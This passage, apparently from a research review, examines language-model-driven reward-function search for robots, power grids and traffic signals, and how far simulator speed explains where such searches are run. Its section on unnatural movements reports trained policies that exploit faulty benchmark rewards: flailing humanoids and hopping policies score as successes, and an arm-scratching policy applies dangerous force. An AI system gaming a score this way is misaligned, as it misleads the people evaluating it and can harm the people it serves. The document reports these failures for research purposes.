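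In the smaller searches, running more rounds worked better than testing more candidates per round. Five rounds of eight candidates beat three rounds of 16 on every task, despite using fewer candidates in total. In the largest searches, however, five rounds of 24 scored slightly higher than seven rounds of 16. Adding rounds to a small search is inconvenient for a group with a slow simulator, because rounds have to run one after another, no matter how many machines are available.

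The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain than they look, because Chang and colleagues used their five seeds only to repeat the final training with each winning reward function. A second search with the same budget could have found a noticeably better or worse reward function.

### A search with only four candidates

*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) used far fewer candidates. It compared its own system, RoboForge, with a version of Eureka that ran only two rounds of two candidates. RoboForge first generates a reference motion for the robot to imitate, then revises the motion, the reward function or both based on the trained policy's behavior. The tests covered 19 tasks, including bows, handstands and a happy walk, on four robots in Isaac Lab rather than Isaac Gym.

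Eureka had only four candidates so that its training budget would match RoboForge's. RoboForge could train up to three policies per task, each for 3,000 PPO iterations (rounds of data collection and updates), for a maximum of 9,000. Four Eureka candidates at 2,250 iterations each also total 9,000, or about 885 million environment steps.

In one study, 57 participants rated the behaviour of policies from the Eureka-style search 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for RoboForge. But this baseline tried only four candidates, a twentieth of the number in one original Eureka search. It also had no reference motions, and its winning candidate was picked by an AI agent rather than by a fixed task score.

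The lack of reference motions probably explains much of the gap. A third method, which trained a single policy to imitate a reference motion without any revisions, received 3.6 with a third of the training budget. For these expressive movements, giving the policy a reference motion seems to have helped more than searching for a reward function, at least with so few candidates.

A small search doesn't necessarily mean the simulator was slow. Li, He and colleagues used a fast simulator with 4,096 parallel environments but kept the search small to make the comparison fair.

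### Why none of these experiments tests simulator speed

Within each set of comparisons, every method ran on the same fast simulator. The experiments therefore show that reward search works well when simulation is fast, but not that it would fail when simulation is slow. A direct test would run the same search on the same tasks with a fast and a slow simulator, give both runs the same amount of time or money, and compare the resulting reward functions.

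Ma and colleagues ran Eureka once on a CPU simulator, to check that it could work with different code. On the MuJoCo version of the humanoid task, Eureka's reward function produced a running speed of 7.7, compared with 5.9 for the human one, so the method doesn't depend on Isaac Gym. But the team gives no separate run time for this test, so readers can't tell how much longer the search took.

The cost of a CPU search can be roughly estimated from the search times in R2E. In the earlier comparison of MuJoCo on a CPU and MuJoCo Warp on an RTX 4090, 364 CPU cores matched one GPU on a walking humanoid. If the same ratio held here, and simulation took up all of the search time, the ant search would need about 1,200 core-hours and the kettle search about 17,700, or about $47 and $700 at 4 cents per core-hour. A single 64-core machine would need 18 hours for the ant and 12 days for the kettle. The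 ratio could be quite different for robot hands in Isaac Gym, but a search of 80 candidates looks possible on CPUs, though slow.

Chang and colleagues' results for smaller budgets can partly stand in for the missing experiment. A simulator a quarter as fast would allow roughly 20 candidates in the machine time that 80 take now. Judging by the table, the ant's score would drop by 16 percent, the AllegroHand's by 19 percent, and the success rate on the pen task from 90 to 60 percent. At the ratio above, a 64-core machine would be nearly six times slower than one RTX 4090, which leaves time for about 14 candidates, slightly fewer than the smallest search in the table. With a simulator a hundred times slower, the same machine time would not be enough to train a policy on even one candidate.

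## Experiments that compare search methods across several simulators

Two studies from autumn 2026 ran the same search methods in several simulators, some GPU-parallel and some CPU-based. Li and colleagues tested the methods on robots, a power grid and traffic signals. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers only robots but repeats every search five or ten times. Neither study ran the same task in both a fast and a slow simulator, so they can't isolate the effect of simulator speed. They do give running times for whole searches on CPUs, which the Isaac Gym experiments lack.

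### Robots, a power grid and traffic signals

Li and colleagues compared their method, Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization (ARBO), with Eureka, R★, REvolve, RF-Agent and ShinkaEvolve. All six used the same language model and the same training settings. Each method could try 128 candidates per task, or 72 for walking robots.

Two of the four domains ran on GPUs. In Isaac Gym, the policies learned ten two-handed tasks from Bi-DexHands. In Isaac Lab, the four-legged robot ANYmal-D and the two-legged robot Cassie learned to follow speed commands on flat and rough ground.

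The power-grid task ran on CPUs in Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE, France's transmission system operator. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, says the simulator is mainly used as the basis for a series of competitions in running a power network. At each step, which covers five simulated minutes, the policy picks one of 273 actions, such as disconnecting a line or changing a generator's output, and Grid2Op recalculates the power flow. A line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects, which shifts its load onto neighbouring lines and can cause a blackout.

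The task score is averaged over 16 four-week scenarios. Doing nothing scores 0, matching a safe reference operation scores 80, and an immediate blackout scores −100. The test grid was small, with 538 observed values, compared with 4,295 for the larger grid in *HUGO* (2024), a study of grid control.

The traffic tasks came from RESCO, a benchmark that runs on the traffic simulator SUMO. According to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), the learning program requests traffic data from SUMO at fixed intervals and sends back a signal setting, then SUMO advances by a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues used a single intersection and an eight-signal network in Cologne, a seven-signal district of Ingolstadt, and an artificial grid of 16 intersections. Each intersection had its own learner, and the task score was the average delay in the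 best training episode.

### Minutes per candidate

All searches ran on one server with four RTX 4090 GPUs and a 112-thread CPU. The times below cover training and evaluation. The last column is the average time multiplied by the number of candidates, which is the total time if the candidates had run one after another.

| Simulator | Task | Average minutes per candidate | 10th to 90th percentile | Hours for one search |
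|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (GPU) | Swing a cup | 44 | 11–62 | 94 |
| | Lift underarm | 73 | 56–91 | 156 |
| | Close a door | 65 | 57–73 | 139 |
| | Hand over an object | 42 | 38–47 | 90 |
| | Grasp and place | 23 | 16–32 | 49 |
| | Stack blocks | 60 | 51–73 | 128 |
| | Open a bottle cap | 70 | 65–77 | 149 |
| | Pour from a kettle | 134 | 111–162 | 286 |
| | Catch underarm | 46 | 33–62 | 98 |
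| | Catch abreast | 42 | 31–58 | 90 |
| Isaac Lab (GPU) | ANYmal-D, flat ground | 72 | 48–96 | 86 |
| | ANYmal-D, rough ground | 114 | 87–139 | 137 |
| | Cassie, flat ground | 67 | 37–106 | 80 |
| | Cassie, rough ground | 76 | 57–97 | 91 |
| Grid2Op (CPU) | Power grid | 11 | 10–13 | 23 |
| SUMO (CPU) | Cologne, 1 signal | 9 | 7–10 | 19 |
| | Cologne, 8 signals | 22 | 19–24 | 47 |
| | Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 28 | 26–31 | 60 |
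| | Artificial grid, 16 signals | 61 | 52–72 | 130 |

One search on each of the 19 tasks comes to about 1,950 hours, or 81 days. The total for all six methods is 16 months, so the study depended on training many candidates at the same time.

Surprisingly, the CPU tasks were often quicker than the robot-hand tasks. A candidate reward function took 11 minutes on the power grid and an average of an hour on the robot hands. Among the CPU tasks, only the 16-signal traffic grid took as long as a typical hand task.

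### Why the CPU tasks were quicker

The CPU runs were quick because each power-grid policy trained for only 10,240 environment steps, or about five weeks of simulated operation.

Li and colleagues trained the hand policies for 3,000 PPO iterations and the walking robots for 800. They don't state how many parallel environments they ran, so the total steps can only be estimated from other work. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Bi-DexHands and ran it with 2,048 environments. If each environment contributes eight steps per iteration, as in Isaac Gym's Shadow Hand task, a full hand run would have about 49 million steps, 4,800 times as many as the power grid's policies had. A walking run would have about 79 million steps with the batch size that Rudin and colleagues chose.

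The simulators' speeds differ almost as much. Chen and colleagues measured more than 30,000 frames per second on one RTX 3090, and at that speed 49 million steps would take 27 minutes. On the power grid, 10,240 training steps took 11 minutes, or only 16 steps per second. This understates Grid2Op's speed, because the 11 minutes include evaluation, in which a policy that avoids every blackout plays through 129,024 steps. Counting one such evaluation raises the estimate to about 210 steps per second. On Grid2Op, 49 million steps would therefore take somewhere between three days and five weeks.

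The GPU-parallel simulator gave each hand policy thousands of times as much experience in about five times the running time. Researchers can use a fast simulator to shorten each run or to train for longer, and they trained the hand policies for longer.

The traffic policies also had short runs, of 40 episodes each. Li and colleagues trained them with deep Q-learning, which reuses old data. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) compares several learning methods on a similar traffic grid, with 100 training episodes for those based on deep Q-learning and 1,400 for PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023) also reports 1,400 episodes per run. At Li and colleagues' speed of about a minute and a half per episode on the 16-signal grid, a run of 1,400 episodes would take 36 hours, and a search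 over 128 candidates would take 190 days if they ran one at a time.

The minutes in the table also overstate how much GPU time each hand candidate used. Li and colleagues trained the candidates in each batch in parallel, so several probably shared a GPU and slowed one another down. Chang and colleagues needed 36 GPU-minutes per candidate for the kettle task on the same GPU model, compared with 134 minutes in the table. Running three or four candidates per GPU would explain the difference, although the training settings may also differ. The CPU candidates shared a processor too, so the table doesn't show how fast any of these tasks would run alone.

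These CPU searches are evidence against the strongest claim about GPU-parallel simulators, that automated reward search requires them. One server completed searches of 128 candidates on a power grid and on real road networks, simulating both on CPUs. But the power grid was small and all the training runs were short, so the result may not extend to tasks that take tens of millions of steps to learn.

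### Results in the four domains

The older methods show the language model only a few earlier candidates at a time. When Li and colleagues ran a tree search similar to RF-Agent on seven hand tasks, 77 percent of its 684 candidates neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt, so the search made little use of the results of those training runs.

ARBO keeps every candidate's code, score, training record and error messages in files that a language-model agent can search. The agent also keeps notes on suspected problems and what to try next. A fixed schedule determines whether the agent refines the best candidate or starts again with a different design. The agent can't change the recorded results or run the evaluation itself.

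On the robot hands, ARBO's best candidates reached an average success rate of 92 percent, compared with 79 for Eureka, 74 for ShinkaEvolve, 71 for RF-Agent, 66 for REvolve and 64 for R★. The paper's headline gain of 29.9 percent is relative to the average of the five rivals; the gain over Eureka is 16 percent. More than half of the lead over Eureka comes from two tasks. ARBO scored 98 percent at grasping and placing an object, where Eureka scored 53, and 81 percent at stacking blocks, where Eureka scored 53 and ShinkaEvolve 92. These scores appear to come from a single search per task, so a second search could change some of the rankings.

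For the walking robots, ARBO led early, but the other methods closed most of the gap by the end. On the traffic tasks, all six methods finished at nearly the same level, and ARBO's gain was about 5 percent below the average of the others.

The methods differed most clearly on the power grid. ARBO's policy completed the most four-week scenarios, ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and the other four methods' policies completed none. Li and colleagues report that ARBO scored 192.8 percent above the average of the other methods. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale's zero point, which here is the score for doing nothing.

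They attribute the pattern to how often each task provides feedback. Traffic delay can be measured at every step, so many reward functions work well. The power grid's score is known only after a blackout or at the end of a scenario, and a poor reward function gives the policy little guidance before then. The largest and smallest differences between methods both occurred in CPU domains, so simulator speed doesn't seem to determine how much a better search method helps.

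The choice of language model mattered more. Li and colleagues repeated the search with other models on one task from each domain. With MiniMax-Text-01, which doesn't reason before it answers, ARBO made almost no progress and on most of the tasks found no reward function better than the reference. Fast training did not make up for a weak model here or in Gao and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini.

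### Spending tokens to save training runs

On the robot hands, ARBO had a higher average score after 64 candidates than any other method had after 128. At the token prices assumed earlier, its 64 candidates would cost about $18 in language-model calls, compared with $3 for Eureka's 128. ARBO would therefore cost $15 more in calls but need 64 fewer training runs. If each run takes 20 GPU-minutes, roughly what Chang and colleagues measured on similar tasks, that would save 21 GPU-hours, or about $43.

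The same exchange makes less sense for the power grid. If a training run there uses one CPU core for 11 minutes, 64 runs cost about 50 cents. ARBO may still be worth using because it finds a better reward function, but not as a way to save computing time. It is most useful when each training run is expensive, as with a hard task on a slow simulator.

### Six published methods on four robot benchmarks

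*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents BIRD, a framework that rebuilds published search methods from shared code so that differences in programming don't affect the comparison. The researchers ran Eureka, R★, RF-Agent, REvolve, RDA and two methods of their own on 21 tasks, and CARD on 15 of them. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model's ratings. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

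Ten of the tasks come from Meta-World, in which a robot arm opens windows, presses buttons and moves objects. Five are standard MuJoCo tasks with simple bodies. Four come from Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a simulated person with tasks such as eating or brushing teeth. The last two, from HumanoidBench, require a humanoid to walk and crawl.

The last two columns below are calculated from the total hours per benchmark in the paper's compute appendix. The time per candidate accounts for CARD's smaller searches. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, an hour appears to mean one hour on eight threads of a 128-thread server. For the other two benchmarks, it means one hour on an H200, a data-centre GPU.

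| Benchmark | Where the physics ran | Steps per candidate | Searches | Total hours | Hours per search | Minutes per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | CPU | 1 million | 800 | 4,200 | 5.3 | 9 |
| MuJoCo | CPU | 1 million | 400 | 1,400 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Assistax | GPU | 20 million | 214 | 1,600 | 7.5 | 11 |
| HumanoidBench | CPU | 1 million | 93 | 2,200 | 24 | 35 |

Only Assistax ran its physics on an accelerator. HumanoidBench also used a GPU, but Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) explain in *FastTD3* that its physics can't run in parallel on a GPU. They ran the simulation in separate CPU processes, so the H200 probably handled only the learning.

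If a thread costs 4 cents an hour, as a core did in the earlier calculation, each Meta-World search cost less than $2 in computing time. A search with Eureka's original budget of 400 candidates would cost about $19 and take less than four hours on the whole 128-thread server. The language model may well have cost more than the training. Across all four benchmarks, the searches used about 1.5 million tokens each, which would cost between $1.50 and $7 at the earlier prices. Those prices are probably too low for Claude Opus 5, the model that wrote the reward functions.

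These searches show that a group can test hundreds of candidate reward functions without a GPU-parallel simulator when a task needs only a million steps. The researchers deliberately used a modest learning algorithm, because a stronger one solves several Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward function, which leaves little need for a search.

### Twenty times the steps on Assistax

The researchers gave each Assistax candidate 20 million steps instead of one million because its simulator was fast. Its predecessor, Assistive Gym, provides a rough comparison. In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) trained policies for 40 million steps in about 20 minutes on a GPU, using MuJoCo XLA (MJX). An equivalent run in Assistive Gym took 8.3 hours on a CPU.

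At that rate, a candidate with 20 million steps would take just over four hours in Assistive Gym, and a search over 40 candidates would take a week instead of 7.5 hours. With only one million steps, each candidate would take about 12 minutes on the CPU, compared with 11 minutes for 20 million steps on the GPU. A group without the fast simulator could therefore have searched the same number of candidates in about the same time, but with a twentieth of the training for each. It is unknown whether such short runs would be enough to distinguish good reward functions from bad ones.

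Hinckeldey and colleagues call their 25-fold speedup indicative because the two programs also organise training differently. They also simplified the physics to suit MJX, using simple shapes and ignoring collisions between parts that were unlikely to touch.

Other researchers with GPU-parallel simulators also choose long runs. *ROOT* (2026), another comparison of reward search methods, reports 20 to 30 million steps per candidate in MJX and about 98 million in Isaac Lab.

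### A faster learning algorithm on HumanoidBench

Searches on HumanoidBench became practical mainly because of a better learning algorithm. In the original *HumanoidBench* (2024) tests, runs of two to ten million steps took about 48 hours each. Forty such runs would take 80 days on one machine. Seo and colleagues' FastTD3 algorithm collects data from many parallel environments and trains on very large batches. It solved a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100. The BIRD researchers combined it with a newer network design and stopped after one million steps, which took about 35 minutes.

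This is a partial substitute for a GPU-parallel simulator, but it makes the search depend on one algorithm. When Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid with FastTD3 using a reward function that suited PPO, the robot moved its arms abruptly. After they adjusted the function for FastTD3, PPO learned slowly with it and the robot walked too slowly. A group that searches with one algorithm and deploys another may therefore have to revise the winning reward function.

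### What more rounds and extra features added

REvolve did best of the six published methods on three of the four benchmarks, while RDA did better than REvolve on HumanoidBench. The remaining methods were too close to rank with confidence. But in Li and colleagues' robot-hand tests, Eureka led the older methods and REvolve came fourth of five. The order evidently depends on the tasks, the language model or details of the set-up, so a method's rank in one simulator is weak evidence of its rank in another.

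CARD used a tenth as many training runs as the other methods and scored lower, but by less than the researchers had expected. They take this as a sign that testing more candidates per round brings diminishing returns.

They also tried different ways of splitting a budget of 80 Eureka candidates into rounds on the ten Meta-World tasks. A single round of 80, in which the language model received no feedback, did at least as well as five rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues had not made this comparison when they called evolutionary search indispensable. With only 16 candidates, the split made no difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and picking up an object), a single round did worst.

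This result is encouraging for a group with a slow simulator and many machines, because all the candidates in a single round can train at once. The result may not hold for harder tasks, such as Chang and colleagues' pen task, where a single round of 16 candidates did much worse than five rounds of four.

Later rounds may add little because the first reward functions are already good. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best candidate and the benchmark's reward function, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and about 0.7 means unrelated. On Meta-World, the best candidates from most methods were about 0.2 away and moved slightly further away over five rounds. Being closer to the benchmark's reward function did not predict a higher task score, so a search can improve the policy without reproducing the human-written reward function.

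The study also tested 30 features of search methods, one at a time, on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward from its own candidate function
- giving the language model a summary of the training results
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation

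With 30 features and 95 percent confidence intervals, fewer than one useless feature would look helpful by chance on average, so most of these four effects are probably real. None of the four features needs extra training runs, and all could be used with a slow simulator. The two new methods, which combine several simple features, ranked first and second overall.

### High scores for unnatural movements

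Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how completely each policy did its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the movement looked. They did not know which search method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's scores on Meta-World (rank correlation 0.78), but much less well on Assistax (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26).

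On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 filmed policies earned more than 75 percent of the reward that counts as success. The raters found all nine unnatural, and some policies flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm had caused this, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. The problem was therefore the benchmark's reward, which most of the search methods had used to choose their winners.

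One Assistax policy scored well at scratching a person's arm, a task that calls for 3 newtons of force, but at one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Neither a human rater nor a vision-language model can reliably judge such a force from video.

The vision-language model also had trouble rating good policies. Its ratings matched people's on low-scoring clips, but its average error almost doubled on high-scoring ones, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two people rated the clips, which is too few to settle what counts as natural, and they agreed less on naturalness than on completion. Faster simulation would not have prevented any of these failures, because the searches would have tested more candidates against the same faulty scores. People would also have had more policies to check.

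## Where published reward searches have been run, and the rival explanations

Many of the best-known reward searches trained simulated robots in Isaac Gym. Speed is one possible reason, but Isaac Gym's tasks also come with automatic scores, readable code and human-written reward functions. Once Ma and colleagues had published results on these tasks, later researchers had another reason to use them. The use of Isaac Gym is therefore not good evidence by itself that fast simulation is important.

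### A table of published searches

BIRD, the framework behind *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, implements 14 published methods. One is the 2009 grid-world search by Singh and colleagues, and the other 13 date from 2023 to 2026. The table below includes nine of these 13, BIRD's own two recipes (ERA-U and ERA-S, counted as one method), and Li and colleagues' ARBO. It also includes Auto MC-Reward, a Minecraft method that the BIRD researchers cite, and five searches from earlier sections.

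In *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one reward function at a time and revised it using a person's comments on videos of the trained policy. CARD, from *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), also writes one function per round, but skips training when a new function fails to rank recorded successes above recorded failures. DrEureka extends Eureka to policies for physical robots, and another method designs rewards for a driver in the racing game Gran Turismo.

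| Method | Domain | Simulator | GPU-parallel | Candidates per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards (2023) | Robots | MuJoCo | No | No policy training |
| Text2Reward (2023) | Robots | ManiSkill2, Meta-World, MuJoCo | No | 1 to 3 |
| Eureka (2023) | Robots | Isaac Gym | Yes | 80 |
| DrEureka (2024) | Robots | Isaac Gym | Yes | – |
| CARD (2024) | Robots | ManiSkill2, Meta-World | No | About 3 |
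| REvolve (2024) | Driving, robots | AirSim, MuJoCo | No | 112 |
| Auto MC-Reward (2024) | Video game | Minecraft | No | – |
| R★ (2025) | Robots | Isaac Gym | Yes | 80 |
| Gran Turismo method (2025) | Video game | Gran Turismo | No | – |
| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | Household tasks in text | Text environment | No | 16 rounds |
| RF-Agent (2026) | Robots | Isaac Gym | Yes | 80 or 512 |
| R2E (2026) | Robots | Isaac Gym | Yes | 80 |
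| RoboForge (2026) | Robots | Isaac Lab | Yes | Up to 3 |
| ERA-U and ERA-S (2026) | Robots | Meta-World, MuJoCo, HumanoidBench, Assistax | Assistax only | 40 |
| ARBO (2026) | Robots, power grid, traffic | Isaac Gym, Isaac Lab, Grid2Op, SUMO | Robots only | 72 or 128 |
| *Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (2026) | Language-model training | None | No | 50 |
| Metoyer (2026) | Grid worlds | Grid worlds on CPUs | No | 120 |

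A dash means neither BIRD's description nor Li and colleagues' gives the number. Eureka ran five searches per task, and its figure is for one of them. ManiSkill2 is an older version of ManiSkill that simulated physics on CPUs.

The 17 methods cluster strongly in simulated robot control, which accounts for 12 of them, and less strongly in GPU-parallel simulators. Eight of the 12 robot methods used such a simulator for at least some tasks, and six of those used nothing else. None of the five methods outside robotics used one.

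The table leaves out eight methods because neither study names their original simulators. Four are in BIRD (ROSKA, LaRes, RDA and LIMEN). Li and colleagues cite the other four, including EvoNav for robot navigation and DCoPilot for data centres. Depending on which simulators these eight used, between 8 and 16 of the 25 methods used a GPU-parallel one.

The list also favours robotics. BIRD covers only robotic control and excludes Auto MC-Reward as too specialised. Researchers in other fields may describe the same kind of search as objective discovery or automated tuning, and a list built from robotics papers would miss it. It would also miss searches abandoned because training took too long.

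### What each explanation predicts

At least six properties of a domain could attract reward searches. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Where searches should appear |
|---|---|
| Cheap training | Wherever a training run is short, on any hardware, with larger searches where runs are shorter |
| A ready task score | Wherever a program can judge a policy, even if simulation is slow |
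| Readable source code | In open environments written in Python, and rarely in commercial games |
| Free resets and full access to state | In simulators of any speed, and rarely on physical robots |
| Human-written reward functions | On tasks with an expert function to beat |
| Reuse of earlier benchmarks | On the tasks of the first papers, often with the same search settings |

Isaac Gym has all of these properties, so another search there can't show which of them matters. Domains that have only some of them are more informative.

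### Fast simulators without searches, and slow ones with them

Ma and colleagues say they chose Isaac Gym so that Eureka could search as widely as possible and use more computing power. This is direct evidence that speed influenced the most important paper in the field. However, several of the paper's researchers worked at NVIDIA, which makes Isaac Gym, so they might well have used it anyway.

*Text2Reward* appeared a month before Eureka and used the same version of GPT-4 but ran on CPU simulators, so it gives a rough idea of what the model could do without a fast simulator. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, its reward functions did about as well as expert ones or better, usually without any revision. When Xie and colleagues revised a function for stacking cubes, they used only two rounds of feedback. A good language model was therefore enough to produce useful reward functions for many tasks.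 Fast simulation may explain why Eureka could train 400 candidates per task, but Xie and colleagues also had less need for a large search because they wanted people to guide the revisions.

Fast simulators alone did not bring about these searches. Isaac Gym and Brax both came out in 2021, but the table's first searches date from 2023, after GPT-4. The table also has no method that designs rewards for aircraft, even though the fixed-wing aircraft simulator in *FALCON-S* runs millions of steps per second. The aircraft example is weak evidence, since that simulator is from 2026 and researchers have had little time to use it.

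Automated reward search is also older than GPU-parallel robot simulators. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions AutoRL, a 2019 method that tuned the weights of predefined reward components at large scale. Its candidate rewards were much more restricted than programs written by a language model, but it also had to train policies to compare them.

*REvolve* is the clearest case of a large search with slow training. Its driving search trained 16 candidates in each of seven rounds, and each round took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs. The researchers could still run a search of the usual size, but they repeated each search with only two random seeds because of the computing required.

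Most of BIRD's reward searches trained policies in short runs on CPUs, although the researchers had H200 GPUs for other benchmarks. This is consistent with the idea that short runs encourage reward search, but it doesn't suggest a special role for GPU-parallel simulators.

If fast training were the main influence, searches in fast simulators should also be larger. The largest searches in the table were run in Isaac Gym, with 512 candidates for RF-Agent on the two-handed tasks and 400 per task for Eureka. Among the smaller searches, size shows little relationship to simulator speed. REvolve trained 112 candidates in slow simulators, while R★ and R2E trained 80 in Isaac Gym.

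### Searches without a ready task score

Most methods depend on a score that comes with the benchmark. BIRD implements 12 methods that revise reward functions after training policies. In their original form, seven of these rank candidates by the benchmark's score. CARD shows the score to the language model but doesn't rank candidates, and the other four use judgments by people or AI models.

Li and colleagues' choice of domains also fits this explanation, since all four have an automatic task score. The traffic benchmark had no written task descriptions, so the researchers wrote one for each road network. This was easy to do, whereas the lack of a score would have affected every candidate.

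*REvolve* shows how much work it takes to replace an automatic score with human judgment. In each round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of video clips, so seven rounds would require 1,400 comparisons. The search converted these preferences into numbers with the Elo system used to rate chess players. A group that had to recruit judges for every round would probably prefer a benchmark with an automatic score, regardless of simulator speed.

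*REvolve* argues that relying on automatic scores creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who can write a good measure of driving quality could just as easily write a good reward function. This is persuasive for driving, where people struggle to define good driving, but much less so for a robot hand. A program can easily check whether the hand has stacked two blocks, but policies trained on success alone almost never learned the two-handed tasks in Li and colleagues' tests. Such tasks suit an automated search well because success is easy to measure and a useful reward function is hard to write.

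Researchers can sometimes run a search without a ready score. The Gran Turismo method uses a vision-language model to describe clips of trained drivers and a language model to choose the better one. RDA also relies on a vision-language model's ratings. As these models improve, having a ready score may matter less to where researchers run searches.

### Source code, resets and human reward functions

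Source code seems to matter least. Eureka reads the environment's code, but Ma and colleagues note that a description of the available variables can replace it. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short hand-written outline of the robot, the objects and the functions it could call. *REvolve* gave GPT-4 only a list of observation and action variables. The researchers gave them unusual names and left out the simulator's name so that the model couldn't copy a reward function from its training data. The Gran Turismo method worked from a description of the game's states and actions.

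BIRD tested this more directly. It tried 30 features, including adding the environment's source code to the prompt, which was not among the four that clearly helped. A language model needs to know which quantities a reward function can use, but someone can list them by hand for a simulator of any speed.

Simulators can reset automatically and give full access to the state, which helps explain why reward searches are run in simulation. No method in the table trains its candidates on physical robots. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, point out that training on a real robot often requires someone to keep it safe and return it to its starting position. Real robots also don't report the exact position of every object. When Xie and colleagues moved two of their policies to a real arm, they had to estimate cube positions with a depth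 camera and an image-segmentation model.

However, CPU simulators also allow free resets and access to the state, so these properties can't explain why a researcher would choose Isaac Gym over MuJoCo. They help explain the searches on language-model training, where a program can restart from the same prompt any number of times.

Human-written reward functions make a result easier to publish, because the paper can claim to have beaten an expert. Researchers have still run searches without them. Xie and colleagues had no expert functions for tasks such as a backflip, so they watched 100 attempts per task and judged success themselves. Li and colleagues compared some power-grid results with a policy that did nothing. The lack of an expert function is therefore a small obstacle, and it is unrelated to simulation speed.

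### The influence of the first papers

Much of the concentration in Isaac Gym comes from researchers reusing earlier benchmarks. R★, RF-Agent and R2E all ran on tasks that Eureka had used, which made it possible to compare results with earlier work and run the existing code with little modification. Li and colleagues also took their robot-hand tasks from a benchmark that Eureka had used.

*REvolve* used seven rounds of 16 candidates, which its researchers say they chose to mimic Eureka's set-up. A round of 16 is reasonable when a run takes minutes, but *REvolve* used slow simulators, and its runs took days. The size of a published search therefore doesn't always reflect how many candidates were convenient to test in its simulator.

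The same thing happened with CPU simulators. *Text2Reward* used Meta-World in 2023, and CARD and BIRD used it later. By the time of BIRD, several GPU-parallel simulators for robot arms were available, but Meta-World had the advantages of an established benchmark.

Because of this copying, the rows of the table are not independent. Eureka, DrEureka, R★, RF-Agent and R2E could reasonably count as one choice of simulator that four later teams followed. That would leave eight robot methods, four of which involve a GPU-parallel simulator, compared with eight of 12 before. Copying can't explain why Eureka's team chose Isaac Gym, so speed may still have had a large indirect effect through that decision.

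### Rewards as one part of environment shaping

Park and colleagues offer another reason why reward searches cluster on established benchmarks. They argue that reward design is only one part of environment shaping, all the choices that make a task easier to learn. People also decide what the policy observes, what its actions control, where each attempt starts, which goals it practises and when a failed attempt ends.

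In Isaac Gym, for example, the AllegroHand policy chooses target joint positions, which a built-in controller smooths and converts into motor forces. An attempt ends as soon as the hand drops the object. The benchmark's designers made these choices before any reward search began.

Park and colleagues write the full problem as

$$\max_f J(\pi^*; E_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi; f(E_{\text{ref}}))$$

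$E_{\text{ref}}$ is a plain version of the environment, and $f$ is the set of changes that make it easier to learn. The inner search trains a policy $\pi^*$ in the modified environment. The outer search evaluates this policy by its performance $J$ in the unmodified test environment $E_{\text{test}}$. Reward search is the special case in which $f$ changes only the reward function.

To see how much the other parts matter, Park and colleagues removed them one at a time from three Isaac Gym tasks and trained new policies. They tested all the policies in a fully unshaped environment. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

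| Change to the training environment | AllegroHand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor torques as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Entire simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failed attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | not given | −2,516 |

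The humanoid lost only 31 percent of its score with a sparse reward, but nearly all of it with raw torques or the raw simulator state. The AllegroHand failed to learn with a sparse reward. It also failed to learn when failed attempts were allowed to continue, or when every attempt started from the same state. Not every hand-made choice helped in this test. The AllegroHand scored much higher when it trained on a single goal, probably because the unshaped test also used one.

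Park and colleagues then used Eureka's search method on other parts of the ANYmal environment, with its usual budget of 80 candidates. On a scale where perfect tracking of speed commands scores 1, the human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 when it designed only the observations and 0.982 when it designed only the actions. The score fell to 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together, and to 0.536 for the reward and actions. GPT-4 produced no working code for all three at once.

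Designing the parts one after another may not solve the problem either. In a separate test on three tasks, Park and colleagues started from unshaped environments and switched one part at a time to the human design, keeping a change only if the policy improved. This process could get stuck at combinations that no single change would improve, even though better ones existed. Some of the combinations where it got stuck differed from one another in up to four parts.

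These results suggest that a fast simulator is not enough for reward search in a new domain. Someone first has to find suitable observations, actions and starting states, or a search has to find them along with the reward. Searches would therefore be more common on established benchmarks even if every simulator were equally fast. The power-grid task fits this explanation, since Li and colleagues used Grid2Op's official observations and a set of actions from its competitions.

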